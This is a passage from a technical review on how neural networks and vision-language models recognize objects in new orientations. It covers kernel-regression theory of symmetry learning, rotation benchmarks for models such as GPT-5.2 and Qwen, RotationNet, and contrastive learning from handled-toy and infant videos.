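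Like accuracy, specialization rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in the separate networks. The differences were larger for invariance than for selectivity. Madan and colleagues suggest that a shared network has to preserve viewpoint information in layers that would otherwise learn to discard it.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Something else that changes with the training set could cause both the specialization and the accuracy. The scores also measure each unit separately, but a group of units could represent a category reliably even if every unit's response varied with viewpoint.

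### Some objects at every orientation, others at few

In Madan and colleagues' grids, the gaps are spread evenly over the categories. Everyday experience is less even, since people handle mugs in every position but see sofas only upright. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) studied this uneven case in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. In a grid for this case, the rows for the mug and the kettle would be complete, while the rows for the shoe and the chair would each have only one cell filled.

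Each experiment used 50 objects, which were airplanes, cars or block figures like those in Shepard and Metzler's experiment. The network had to identify which of the 50 a picture showed. Identifying a particular airplane is harder than recognizing that something is an airplane. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in training at all orientations. The rest appeared only in a restricted set of orientations, which typically included a full turn about one axis but only small turns about the other two. By a rough calculation, each restricted set covered less than 1 per cent of all orientations.

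The training set always had 200,000 images, or 4,000 per object. Cooper and colleagues trained four kinds of network, including ViT and a network with recurrent connections, until the networks identified essentially all the objects correctly at the orientations used in training. They then tested the networks on the restricted objects at all the remaining orientations.

The networks handled some of these orientations and failed on others:

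| Unseen orientation of a restricted object | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small turn from a trained orientation | An airplane tipped slightly further than in training | Well above chance |
| An in-plane rotation of a trained view | The same view of the airplane, turned in the picture | Well above chance, and better with more fully covered objects |
| A view with a similar silhouette | An airplane from behind, after training from the front | Above chance in some cases |
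| Other out-of-plane rotations | A view that exposes new surfaces and changes the outline | At or below chance |

The below-chance accuracy probably has the same cause as the gap between categories in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Only the fully covered objects appeared in these orientations during training, so a network tends to give their labels to any object in one of these orientations.

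### Predicting where transfer occurs

Cooper and colleagues expressed this pattern as a formula that predicts accuracy at each orientation. For an unseen orientation θ and a trained orientation s, let φ be the angle of the single turn that leads from one to the other, e the axis of that turn and c the camera's line of sight. The two main components are

A(θ) = largest value of 1 − φ/180° over all trained orientations s

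E(θ) = largest value of |c · e| over all trained orientations s

A is 0.9 if the nearest trained orientation is 18 degrees away. E is 1 if the object can reach θ by turning about the line of sight, 0.5 if the best available axis is 60 degrees from the line of sight, and 0 if that axis is perpendicular to it. Two more components apply the same formulas after turning the trained orientations by 180 degrees, to account for similar silhouettes. An S-shaped curve adjusts each of the four components, and their sum is the prediction.

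The correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was above 0.8 in every condition, partly because the researchers tuned the curves' 12 parameters to maximize it. As the number of fully covered objects grew, the E component alone became a better predictor and the A component alone a worse one, so most of the improvement came at in-plane rotations. The silhouette components made little difference overall.

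The same pattern appeared when the fully covered objects were airplanes and the restricted ones were block figures, so the two groups don't have to belong to the same category. Pretraining on ImageNet hardly changed the pattern. Rotating all the training pictures in-plane raised accuracy at the orientations that networks could already partly handle, as expected, since this adds those views to training.

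In ObjectPose, most networks recognised objects rotated in-plane only slightly better than objects rotated in depth, a less favourable result for in-plane rotation than Cooper and colleagues found. But the networks in ObjectPose had trained mainly on upright photographs, whereas Cooper and colleagues' networks had trained on at least ten objects shown at every in-plane rotation.

### What the unit responses show

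Cooper and colleagues also measured how similarly units in the second-to-last layer responded to an object at trained and untrained orientations. If a unit's average responses are p and q, its invariance score is

1 − |p − q| / (p + q)

Responses of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.91, and responses of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.5.

The restricted objects scored higher at the orientations that the formula predicted networks could handle than at the others, and networks with higher scores were more accurate. The fully covered objects also scored higher at those orientations, even though the networks identified them almost perfectly at every orientation. Across experiments, the scores for the two groups of objects mostly differed by only about 0.1.

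The researchers conclude that features shared with the fully covered objects help the network recognize the other objects at angles missing from their training images. For example, a unit might learn to detect one airplane's engine at many angles. If another airplane has a similar engine, the unit also responds to that engine at angles from which the second airplane was never shown in training.

This account fits the data, but the researchers didn't test it by disabling the shared units. The score also counts only units that respond strongly at both sets of orientations, so it leaves out units that respond to an object only in its trained orientations. Those units would be the clearest cases of intolerance.

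It is unclear why generalization mostly stops at in-plane rotations. Cooper and colleagues suspect self-occlusion, which affects only rotations in depth. They argue that the pictures contain enough information, since networks trained on all the objects at all orientations can identify them. But this doesn't show that the restricted views contain enough, because the details that distinguish one airplane from 49 others when seen from below may not appear in any of its training pictures.

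### The missing upright digit

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tried to derive from theory when a symmetry learned on some classes carries over to others. Their training set contains the ten MNIST digits at a range of rotation angles and leaves out only one digit at one angle, such as the upright 5. A network that had learned from the other digits that rotation doesn't change a digit's identity should recognize the upright 5 from its rotated versions.

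With eight angles spaced 45 degrees apart, three kinds of network recognized new examples of the trained combinations well but did much worse on the missing combination. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy on the missing digit rose gradually as the researchers added angles, and the networks succeeded once the angles were close enough together.

### From a wide network to a similarity formula

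The theory starts from a result about very wide networks. The more units a layer has, the less each weight needs to change for the network to fit its training labels. In the limit of infinite width, and with suitably scaled weights, the changes are so small that the network's output depends on them linearly. Training then becomes equivalent to a simpler method called kernel regression, whose output for an image x is

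f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The kernel k(x, xᵢ) measures the similarity between x and training image i, and training sets the weights aᵢ so that f gives the correct labels for the training images. The network's architecture fixes the kernel in advance, so training on rotated 3s cannot increase the similarity between an upright 5 and a rotated 5, no matter how many rotated 3s are used.

Perin and Deny first consider two digits, say a 5 with the label +1 and a 3 with the label −1, each at N angles. They arrange the images in a ring, alternating between the two digits. In the ideal case, the similarity between two images depends only on how many steps apart they are on the ring. The table of all similarities, K, is then circulant, meaning each row is the previous row shifted by one place.

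A circulant table breaks down into waves around the ring, from a constant one to one that alternates at every step. Each wave has a strength λ, its eigenvalue, which shows how strongly the kernel favours that pattern. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 are exactly the fastest wave. If training leaves out one image, the error in the network's output for it is

error = (1/λ_fast) / (average of 1/λ over all waves)

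This follows from a general property of kernel regression. The error on a left-out image equals that image's entry in K⁻¹y divided by its diagonal entry in K⁻¹, where y is the list of labels. Because y is the fastest wave, K⁻¹y equals y/λ_fast. Every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals the average of 1/λ. Since the labels are +1 and −1, the network classifies the missing image correctly if the magnitude of the error is below 1.

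### A worked example with two digits

The smallest useful case has two digits, each shown upright and upside down. Let t be the similarity between a digit and its upside-down version, and s the similarity between the two digits. An image's similarity to itself is 1. The four waves have strengths 1 + t + 2s, 1 − t (twice) and 1 + t − 2s, and the last belongs to the fastest wave. The table shows what happens to the missing upright 5 for two invented sets of similarities.

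| | Digits that look different | Digits that look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to own upside-down version, t | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Similarity between the digits, s | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Strength of the fastest wave | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Average of 1/λ | 1.34 | 1.99 |
| Error | 0.57 | 2.51 |
| Output for the upright 5 | +0.43, correct | −1.51, wrong |

The network trained on the 3 both upright and upside down, but this didn't help it recognize the upright 5. Training on the upright 3 even pushed its output towards the wrong label, because an upright 3 and an upright 5 are somewhat similar. Only training on the upside-down 5 pushed it towards the right label.

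Under the formula, the network succeeds if two conditions hold. The classes must be far enough apart, which strengthens the fastest wave, and the rotated versions of each digit must be close enough together, which raises the average of 1/λ. Increasing t from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first column, for instance, reduces the error from 0.57 to 0.11. Adding more angles also reduces the error, because each image then has closer neighbours of its own class. In both cases the missing image resembles others with the same label, so the network can succeed without having learned anything about rotation.

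### How well the theory fits real digits

Real digits don't form such a regular ring. A round 0 hardly changes when rotated, while a 7 changes a lot, and the two sets of images don't alternate neatly. Perin and Deny made the similarities circulant by averaging them, which they say the theory doesn't justify in advance. They then tested the formula on many pairs of digits, and it agreed well with exact kernel regression for most architectures. Ordinary trained networks with a finite number of units made roughly the same errors.

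The formula was less exact with 13 examples of each digit, but it still predicted which pairs of digits would cause more errors. In a version with all ten digits, it predicted the gradual rise in accuracy as the number of angles increased. Accuracy never jumped suddenly, which might have happened if a network had discovered the symmetry.

The main exception is a convolutional network that averages each feature map over the whole picture at the end. If such a network trains on digits in some positions, it recognizes them in all positions, because shifting an image does not change its similarity to any other image. The theory correctly predicts zero error here. Without the final averaging, recognition in all positions is no longer guaranteed, even though the earlier layers still apply the same filters everywhere.

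The averaging network also made surprisingly small errors on rotated digits, although its design lacks exact rotation symmetry. Perin and Deny cannot fully explain this, but they suspect that rotated copies of a digit share enough local structure, such as short strokes, to keep the averages similar. Networks with exact rotation symmetry avoid the problem by design, at least for in-plane rotation.

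### Why some experiments find transfer

Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture doesn't already contain. Their theory still predicts that a network will recognize an unseen view if it is similar enough to training images of the same class and different enough from those of other classes. Their conclusion therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Madan and colleagues, whose networks recognized withheld combinations, or Cooper and colleagues, who found that tolerance spreads between objects.

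Several of the successes don't require a network to know anything about rotation. A small turn barely changes an airplane's picture, and its front and back views can have nearly the same outline. Training on more combinations of category and viewpoint also gives the network more views of each category. Madan and colleagues' control with distant viewpoints shows that closeness in angle doesn't fully explain their result, but views far apart in angle can still share features that identify a car.

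In one case, the architecture provided the symmetry. The standard network in Madan and colleagues' experiments ends with the averaging step that Perin and Deny describe. When the researchers removed this step, the network's accuracy at naming digits in withheld positions fell to the baseline, even though it had trained on other digits in those positions.

Cooper and colleagues' networks stayed at or below chance on the restricted objects for most rotations in depth, which were the hardest views. If the networks had learned that an object keeps its identity under any rotation, they would have recognized these objects at all orientations. The result agrees with what Perin and Deny expected. Their theory doesn't cover rotation in depth, but they thought networks that fail on simple rotations of a picture would fail on rotations in depth too.

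Experiment and theory still disagree about in-plane rotation. Cooper and colleagues found that networks became better at recognizing restricted objects after in-plane rotation as the number of fully covered objects increased. In the fixed-kernel theory, fully covered classes don't help in this way. The most likely explanation is that an ordinary network's kernel changes as its features change during training. A unit that learns to detect an engine at many angles on one airplane can then detect engines at those angles on another. Perin and Deny acknowledge that they cannot rule out this kind of symmetry learning, and that other data sets or deeper networks might behave differently from theirs.

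The final averaging step could also contribute, since it worked better than expected on rotated digits. But it probably isn't the full explanation, because ViT showed the same pattern in Cooper and colleagues' experiments. A direct test would apply kernel regression, with each network's fixed kernel, to the same airplane pictures. If kernel regression failed on in-plane rotations that the trained networks could handle, the change in features during training would be responsible.

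### Follow-up work in 2026

One response is to add transformed copies of the training examples, but this may be less efficient for combined transformations. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) tested transformers, the family of networks that includes ViT, on sets of 3D points. A few transformed copies were enough to teach the networks some single symmetries, but they struggled more with combinations, such as rotating and shifting an object at once.

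Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, instead gave a network a way to extend rotations beyond its training range. They used MNIST digits on checkerboard backgrounds, rotated to ten angles 36 degrees apart, and trained the network on only the five angles from −72 to 72 degrees. The network turned each image into a list of 70 numbers and used a matrix, called an operator, to represent one 36-degree turn of the digit.

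During training, the network received two rotated copies of the same digit, along with their angles. It undid each rotation by applying the inverse of the operator as many times as needed, and training pushed the two results to match. Because the inverse can be applied repeatedly, five applications can undo a 180-degree turn that never occurred in training. For a new image with an unknown angle, the program tried every possible turn and kept the one whose result was closest to stored examples.

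Accuracy was nearly the same at all ten angles, while the same network without the operator became much less accurate outside its training range. The method worked almost as well when the network had to learn the operator. A similar version for shifts was trained on purely horizontal and purely vertical shifts, and it then handled most combinations of the two.

Unlike ordinary training, this approach requires someone to supply the angles of the training images. Dinh and Deny also note that nobody has yet shown such methods to work for unfamiliar transformations on large, complex data sets. A single layer was enough to prepare a flat digit for the operator, but it is unclear how many layers a network would need before one matrix could represent a solid object's rotation in depth.

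## Vision-language models on rotated objects

Image classifiers recognize objects in new poses mostly when the view resembles something in their training data. Training on captioned images could help, because the web has far more captioned images than labelled ones and captions use more varied words. In contrastive image-text models, this training has narrowed but not closed the performance gap between usual and unusual poses. The best vision-language models can match a photograph to a rotated copy almost perfectly, but they do poorly at judging how far an object has turned.

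### What captions can teach

Suppose a shop's website shows a kettle from the front and from behind, and both photographs have the caption "steel kettle". Contrastive training moves the features of each photograph towards those of the caption, so it also tends to move the two photographs towards each other. If each photograph has a cosine similarity of at least s with the caption, where s is positive, the similarity between the photographs is at least

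2s² − 1

With s = 0.9, the two views must have a similarity of at least 0.62. With s = 0.5, the minimum is −0.5, so their features can be very different. Training mainly rewards the model for scoring the right caption above the wrong ones, which doesn't require a high s. A shared name therefore encourages different views to have similar features but doesn't guarantee it.

Some captions also mention the view, as in "upside-down kettle" or "rear view of a van". Such captions could teach a model to keep information about pose while still connecting the picture to the object's name.

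Captions can't make up for views missing from the training images. If the images never show the underside of a kettle, for example, no caption connects the word "kettle" to that view. A written description of the flat base might help a model that can reason about parts, but the model would first have to recognize the base in the picture.

### Contrastive models

The results for contrastive models fit this account. In Ollikka and colleagues' two-label test, SigLIP beat the vision networks on rotated objects but still did worse on them than on upright ones, and CLIP did worse than guessing on accidental views of household products.

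Training with captions evidently doesn't make a model's image features invariant to rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* trained a linear classifier to take the features of a handwritten character and of its rotated copy and estimate the angle between them. The classifier chose among nine angles from 10 to 90 degrees and was tested on scripts it hadn't been trained on. It was right 78 per cent of the time with SigLIP's features and 83 per cent with CLIP's, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. With features from DINOv2, which was trained without captions, it was right 93 per cent of the time.

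A model can keep pose information without getting worse at naming objects if it represents pose and identity separately. The classifier's success doesn't show that CLIP and SigLIP do this.

### Matching a picture to its rotated copy

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* also tested six vision-language models on pairs of pictures, always with the question "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The second picture was a rotated copy of the first in half the pairs, and of a different picture in the other half. The model has to match pictures across in-plane rotation but doesn't have to name anything.

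The pictures were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of dogs, elephants, giraffes, horses, people, guitars and houses, with 200 in each style. A separate test used handwritten characters from 50 scripts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50. The numbers in the Qwen models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Photographs, 10–90° | Sketches, 10–90° | Photographs, 90°, 180° and 270° | Sketches, 90°, 180° and 270° | Characters, 10–90° |
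|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.9 | 95.6 | 99.5 | 92.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.7 | 90.3 | 92.7 | 86.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.7 | 73.1 | 77.7 | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 82.1 | 76.0 | 64.6 | 52.8 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4 | 53.4 | 59.4 | 52.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.1 | 52.7 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 51.0 |

Only the two smallest models were near chance on photographs. Nearly all the errors on the photographs and sketches were missed matches. In the 10-to-90-degree test, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly rejected every pair of different photographs but accepted only 4 per cent of the rotated copies. Its accuracy, the average of the two rates, was about 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for answering "no" every time.

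The two sets of angles aren't directly comparable. Turning a photograph by 45 degrees leaves empty corners, which the researchers filled with white, so the picture looks rotated. Right-angle turns leave no empty corners, but they include larger rotations. Either difference could explain why Qwen3-VL-30B fell from 82 to 65 per cent on photographs.

The researchers think the models did better on photographs because they recognized the subject instead of comparing shapes. A model can reject a pair showing a dog and a guitar just by naming both. But GPT-5.2 rejected 99.95 per cent of the pairs of different photographs, so if any of those pairs showed two dogs, it must have used more than their names. Colour may also have helped, because rotation doesn't change a photograph's colours. A brown dog on green grass is easy to match without analysing its shape, but a black-and-white sketch lacks this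 cue.

Familiarity doesn't fully explain the results for characters. GPT-5.2 scored 68 per cent on handwritten English letters, compared with 76 per cent across the 50 scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse on handwritten English letters than across the scripts, though it scored 89 per cent on printed ones. Nine human participants made no mistakes on 60 pairs from five scripts, taking between 2 and 3 seconds per pair.

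All six models were nearly perfect when asked to name the object instead. However, the prompt listed the seven possible answers and included the upright picture as well as the rotated one, so a model could answer correctly without recognizing the rotated object.

### From image features to an answer

Vision-language models usually have an image encoder, which turns the picture into features, and a language model, which uses those features to write the answer. A wrong answer could come from either part. Using features from the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a linear classifier identified a character's rotation angle 83 per cent of the time, but the complete model was at chance on the yes-or-no question.

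This suggests that the language model makes poor use of the features. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier trained on labelled examples and never had to reject a different character. Another vision-language model, Idefics2, which uses SigLIP as its encoder, had the opposite bias. On Tengwar, a script invented by Tolkien, it accepted 99 per cent of the rotated copies but rejected none of the different characters.

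The researchers then trained only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,729 sketches with simple descriptions, such as "a sketch of a dog". None of the training examples mentioned or showed rotation, but the model's accuracy at matching rotated sketches rose from 56 to 91 per cent. The researchers conclude that learning the names helped the language model use shape information that the encoder already provided. A simpler explanation is that the model got better at naming these seven kinds of subject, then compared the names. Testing it on pairs of different dogs would help distinguish the two explanations.

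### Predicting what a rotated picture will show

A person can work out that 86 reads as 98 upside down without turning the page. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in nine openly available models, the largest of which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Its test, RotOutBench, uses only 180-degree in-plane rotations. Each model read a picture of a short string, read the rotated picture, and then predicted the rotated reading from the original picture alone.

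Six of the nine models read more than 93 per cent of the strings correctly in both pictures, but only 0.3 to 6.1 per cent of their predictions were right. One wrong character made an answer wrong, but the same models had passed reading tests that were scored just as strictly.

The difficulty isn't purely visual. When Wang and colleagues gave models the strings as ordinary text, predicting the rotated version was still much harder than reading it. This prediction requires replacing each character with its upside-down counterpart and reversing the order. In Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the features during prediction came to resemble those from reading the rotated picture, but the final answer still tended towards the original string.

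RotOutBench also has 68 pairs of illustrations, icons and other pictures that show something different when upside down. The models gave acceptable open-ended answers for 56 to 75 per cent of the original pictures and 41 to 59 per cent of the rotated ones. They correctly predicted what a picture would show after rotation in only 9 to 26 per cent of cases. The lower scores on rotated pictures don't measure how well a model names an ordinary upside-down object, because these pictures were chosen for their second meaning.

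The models also failed to pick the rotated version of a picture from four candidates. They scored between 18 and 26 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With only 68 questions, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the differences between models could easily be due to chance. Qwen3-VL-8B performed at chance here, as it did on rotated photographs in the yes-or-no test.

### Judging how far an object has turned

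*Rotated, but How Far?* tests 12 vision-language models on rotation in depth. The models answered eight kinds of question about photographs of 73 products, each turned about its vertical axis on a turntable. The table compares GPT-5.4, the best model overall, with the best open model and five people on seven of the eight kinds of question. All figures are percentages.

| Question | Guessing | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | People |
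|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50.0 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3 | 40.7 | 53.1 | 88.9 |
| Is it less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 33.3 | 37.0 | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 11.1 | 24.7 | 34.6 | 56.5 |
| Which picture shows the left side, for example? | 33.3 | 65.3 | 75.9 | 100.0 |
| Which of two turns is larger, or are they equal? | 33.3 | 48.6 | 56.4 | 72.1 |
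| Which picture shows the object after a given turn? | 25.0 | 32.8 | 37.5 | 87.2 |

Models scored high on the first question, but they only had to detect whether the two pictures were identical. When the object hadn't turned, both pictures were the same photograph.

People also found exact angles hard, but they usually chose a nearby one, such as 45 degrees instead of 30. Three open models that the researchers examined closely answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees between 92 and 100 per cent of the time, although these angles were correct for only a third of the questions. GPT-5.4 chose one of these three angles 69 per cent of the time. The open models gave almost the same range of answers when the researchers removed the pictures.

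Again, the models' internal features contained some of the information missing from their answers. Linear classifiers trained on these features classified small, medium and large turns better than the models did. *Rotated, but How Far?* used this finding to build RotationCue, a small program that estimates the range of the turn from the image encoder's features and adds the estimate to the prompt as text. RotationCue was trained on other objects, including those in ALOI.

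RotationCue raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on the eight kinds of question from 46.8 to 58.0 per cent, above GPT-5.4's 54.4. Supplying the correct information in the same format gave an average of only 65.3 per cent, so some of the errors must come from how the model uses the information, or from questions that need a more precise angle than the three broad ranges provide.

### Different cameras in one robot scene

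Robots often have several cameras, which show the same objects from different viewpoints. Feng, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Across Views*, wrote 1,708 multiple-choice questions about scenes viewed this way. GPT-5 did best of the models, answering 56.4 per cent correctly, while people averaged 91.0 per cent. Guessing would get about 20 per cent.

Two of the eight question types are closest to recognizing an object from a new viewpoint. In one, a model sees an object in one camera's image and has to find it in the other cameras' images. GPT-5 was right 29.0 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.5 per cent and people 95.0 per cent. In the other, the model sees an image from the robot's head camera and chooses the one its gripper camera took at the same moment. GPT-5 scored 44.1 per cent and people 92.2 per cent.

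These scores don't measure the effect of viewpoint alone. The scenes are cluttered, the cameras are at different distances, and the wrong options often show similar objects. There is also no baseline version of the questions with identical viewpoints.

### Prompts and longer reasoning

The wording of the question can change a model's score considerably. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored about 53 per cent on rotated printed letters with the usual yes-or-no question, but 90 per cent when it was offered two full statements, one that the characters were the same and one that they were different. On characters from the 50 scripts, the new wording mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The model accepted 89 per cent of the rotated copies, up from 13, but rejected only 39 per cent of the different characters, down from 95. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed by less than 4 points with either wording.

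Two solved examples in the prompt helped GPT-5.2 much more, raising its accuracy from 64 to 88 per cent on Malayalam characters and from 54 to 83 per cent on Braille, with only a small increase in false matches. These tests used few characters, but the gains are large enough to suggest that GPT-5.2 can compare rotated shapes better than its first scores imply. The same examples lowered Gemini's accuracy on both scripts.

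Changing the prompt left the models' prediction scores in RotOutBench close to zero. Wang and colleagues tried explaining the task more clearly, telling the models not to copy the string, dividing the rotation into steps and giving a general rule.

People recognize rotated objects more accurately when they have more time, so longer reasoning might help models too. But the processes may differ, because in most vision-language models the encoder processes the image once and any further reasoning uses the same features.

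Feng and colleagues found that models designed to reason before answering did better on robot scenes. Claude 3.7 averaged 25.5 per cent without extended reasoning and 31.7 with it. GPT-5 scored 82 per cent on questions about objects' three-dimensional coordinates, while GPT-4.1, an older model without such reasoning, scored 6. GPT-5 scored 29 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 26 on finding the same object in another camera's image. Reasoning may therefore help more with working out spatial relations than with recognizing an object from a new viewpoint, although GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 also differ in other ways.

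Feng and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt telling ordinary models to reason step by step. This changed the averages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4.1 by less than half a point. Feng and colleagues report a gain of 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B, but its scores on the eight kinds of question imply a gain of only about 1 point. The prompt still asked for a single line with the chosen letter, so the models may have had no chance to write out their reasoning.

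*Rotated, but How Far?* limited answers to 32 tokens, or word pieces, in its main tests, which left little room for written reasoning. When three small models were asked to reason step by step in a separate test, two improved by less than 1 point on average and the third got worse by 3.3 points. Adding five worked examples raised scores by 1.4 to 5.5 points. These results suggest that simple changes to the prompt don't solve the problem for small models, but they don't show what GPT-5.4 could do with much longer reasoning.

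### Answer options and familiar test images

No model in these four studies had to name an object rotated in depth without a list of answers. The Gemini 1.5 models that matched people in Ollikka and colleagues' test also had two labels to choose from. A list can help a model that recognizes only one part of an object, because that part may be enough to exclude the other options. An open question avoids this, but researchers then have to decide whether "jug" is an acceptable answer for a pitcher. Wang and colleagues handled this by preparing a list of acceptable words for each picture.

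Models may also have trained on some of the test images. The handwritten characters have been public since 2015 and the product photographs since 2022, and the illustrations in RotOutBench came from the web. Training on an upright picture of a dog would help a model name the dog in a rotated copy, but it would help less with questions about angles, since an ordinary caption doesn't give the number of degrees between two photographs. Prior training on the images could therefore inflate the high scores for matching photographs, but it can't explain the low scores for judging and predicting rotations.

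## Training on several views of the same object

Captions link two views of a kettle only through the word "kettle". If the training data identifies both pictures as the same kettle, training can link the views directly. RotationNet, an early network of this kind, showed that the results depend heavily on which views the training includes.

### RotationNet and the pose of the training objects

Kanezaki, Matsushita and Nishida (2016), in *RotationNet*, trained a network on images of each object from fixed camera positions, such as 12 in a ring around the object or the 20 corners of a dodecahedron. They gave the network each object's category but not the camera positions, so it had to infer them.

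For every image, RotationNet produces a separate set of category scores for each possible camera position. Each set includes a score for "incorrect view", which should be high if the image came from a different position. A program then looks for the assignment of images to positions that gives the highest product, over all the images, of

score for the category / score for "incorrect view"

With 12 images in a known order around a ring, only 12 assignments are possible. The program tries each one, trains the network on the best, and repeats both steps throughout training.

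Kanezaki and colleagues tested how sensitive this method is to camera positions, using 3D models from 55 categories. When they trained the network on aligned models, so that every chair faced the same way, it classified 90 per cent of aligned test models correctly but only 38 per cent of randomly rotated ones. When they trained it on unaligned models, it classified 73 per cent of the randomly rotated ones correctly.

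When the 3D models are aligned, the cameras capture every chair from the same few directions, so adding more chairs adds no new viewpoints. Unaligned chairs are each turned differently, so the same number of cameras covers many more viewpoints. Training on unaligned models recovered 35 of the 52 percentage points of accuracy that had been lost. Accuracy rose further when a program rotated each test model several times at random and used the highest scores, but that requires a 3D model of the test object.

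RotationNet can also combine several images of a test object. On turntable photographs of 300 household objects, it named the category correctly 96.6 per cent of the time from one image and 99.5 per cent from 12. Most later methods use several views only in training and then recognize an object from a single image.

### Pulling views together and pushing objects apart

Contrastive learning across views doesn't need a fixed list of camera positions. It needs only pairs of images that show the same object, called positive pairs, and images of other objects to compare them with. Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues (2023), in *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play*, used a common version of the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For image i and its partner j, it is

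loss = −log [exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ)]

Here zᵢ is the list of features for image i, and the dot product zᵢ · zⱼ measures how similar two lists are. The sum covers every other image k in the batch, including j. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Suppose a batch has three images, each with two features, and τ is 0.5. The table shows the loss for the side view of the mug before and after some training. The numbers are invented.

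| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mug from the side | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Mug from above | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Kettle | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Similarity of the two mug views | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Similarity of the mug's side view and the kettle | 0.8 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.91 | 0.18 |

Before training, the side view of the mug is more similar to the kettle than to the other view of the mug. The fraction inside the logarithm is exp(1.2) / [exp(1.2) + exp(1.6)], or 0.40, which gives a loss of 0.91. Training moves the two mug views closer together and the kettle farther from them, which raises the fraction to 0.83.

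If the view from above also became (1, 0), the loss would fall further, to 0.13, but the two mug views would then have identical features, with no information about viewpoint. Training can also remove details that matter for naming the object. A mug's handle is visible from some angles and hidden from others, so a feature that responds to the handle makes the views less similar. Reducing the loss therefore tends to weaken this feature, unless the batch also contains handleless cups that the network has to distinguish from the mug.

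A network trained only to minimize the distance between its features for different views of the same object could reduce that distance to zero by giving every picture the same features. Comparing different objects in the loss prevents this, but it can also push apart the features of two different mugs, although they should get the same name.

RotationNet provided information about viewpoint without becoming worse at classifying objects. In one of Kanezaki and colleagues' tests, it classified 89.3 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 88.7 per cent for an ordinary network that provided no information about viewpoint. It also identified the viewpoint correctly 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing among 12 positions.

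### Successive views of handled toys

Successive video frames of a handled object can serve as positive pairs without labels. Sanyal and colleagues used Toybox, a set of videos from head-mounted cameras that show people turning toys and household items in their hands. It has 360 objects in 12 categories, such as cups, ducks and trucks. Each object is turned about all three axes, so the videos include views that turntable videos lack.

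The researchers trained a small network from scratch on 27 objects per category. They then froze its features, trained a linear classifier on labels for a tenth of the images, and tested it on the three remaining objects in each category. The table shows the accuracy for each choice of positive pairs.

| Positive pair | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|
| Two altered copies of one frame | 46.5% |
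| Two frames from one video | 73.8% |
| Frames from any videos of one object | 71.9% |
| Images of any two objects in one category | 69.1% |
| No pairs, ordinary training with category labels | 73.6% |

The first two networks trained on the same frames, so the gain of 27 points came from the pairing, not from extra pictures. The result for pairs from the same category is surprising, because those pairs include information about the labels. Sanyal and colleagues think the loss hurt performance because it still pushed other images of the same category apart.

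Frames only 0.67 seconds apart worked about as well as frames several seconds apart. In a test with more frames per second, such pairs raised accuracy from 48.9 to 74.1 per cent. The researchers put the average difference in viewpoint at 12 degrees, although two full turns in about 20 seconds would make it about 24. Small differences may be enough because training can link distant views through the views between them. If it makes the view at 0 degrees similar to the one at 20, and the one at 20 similar to the one at 40, it also indirectly links the views at 0 and 40.

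The test includes only 36 objects. The labelled images cover the same range of rotations as the test images, so it measures recognition of new objects from familiar viewpoints, not from viewpoints missing from training. Successive frames also share colours, which a network could use to match them without learning about shape, so the researchers randomly changed the colours and cropped the images.

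### What infants see

Toybox shows a small number of objects from many views, whereas ImageNet usually has only one view of each of its many objects. Sanyal and colleagues note that infants' visual experience is closer to Toybox. Recordings from head-mounted cameras show that infants spend much of their time looking at objects they are handling. The order of the views may also help, as it seems to when monkeys' visual cortex learns to tolerate changes in an object's position.

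Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, recorded what infants and their parents saw while playing together with 24 toys. The infants' views were more varied, and networks trained on them recognized objects better than networks trained on the parents' views. They also found that simulating the distribution of the infants' views helped classifiers on images from ordinary cameras.

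*A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) trained networks to connect spoken names with objects in the video. With 200 naming events, the networks scored 16.1 per cent when trained on the infants' video and 8.3 per cent when trained on the parents'. With more events, the networks trained on the infants' video kept improving, while those trained on the parents' levelled off.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of viewpoint. A toy in an infant's hands is probably also closer to the camera and surrounded by less clutter than the same toy seen by a parent across the table. Cropping both sets of images to the toy and matching its size would make the test of viewpoint fairer.

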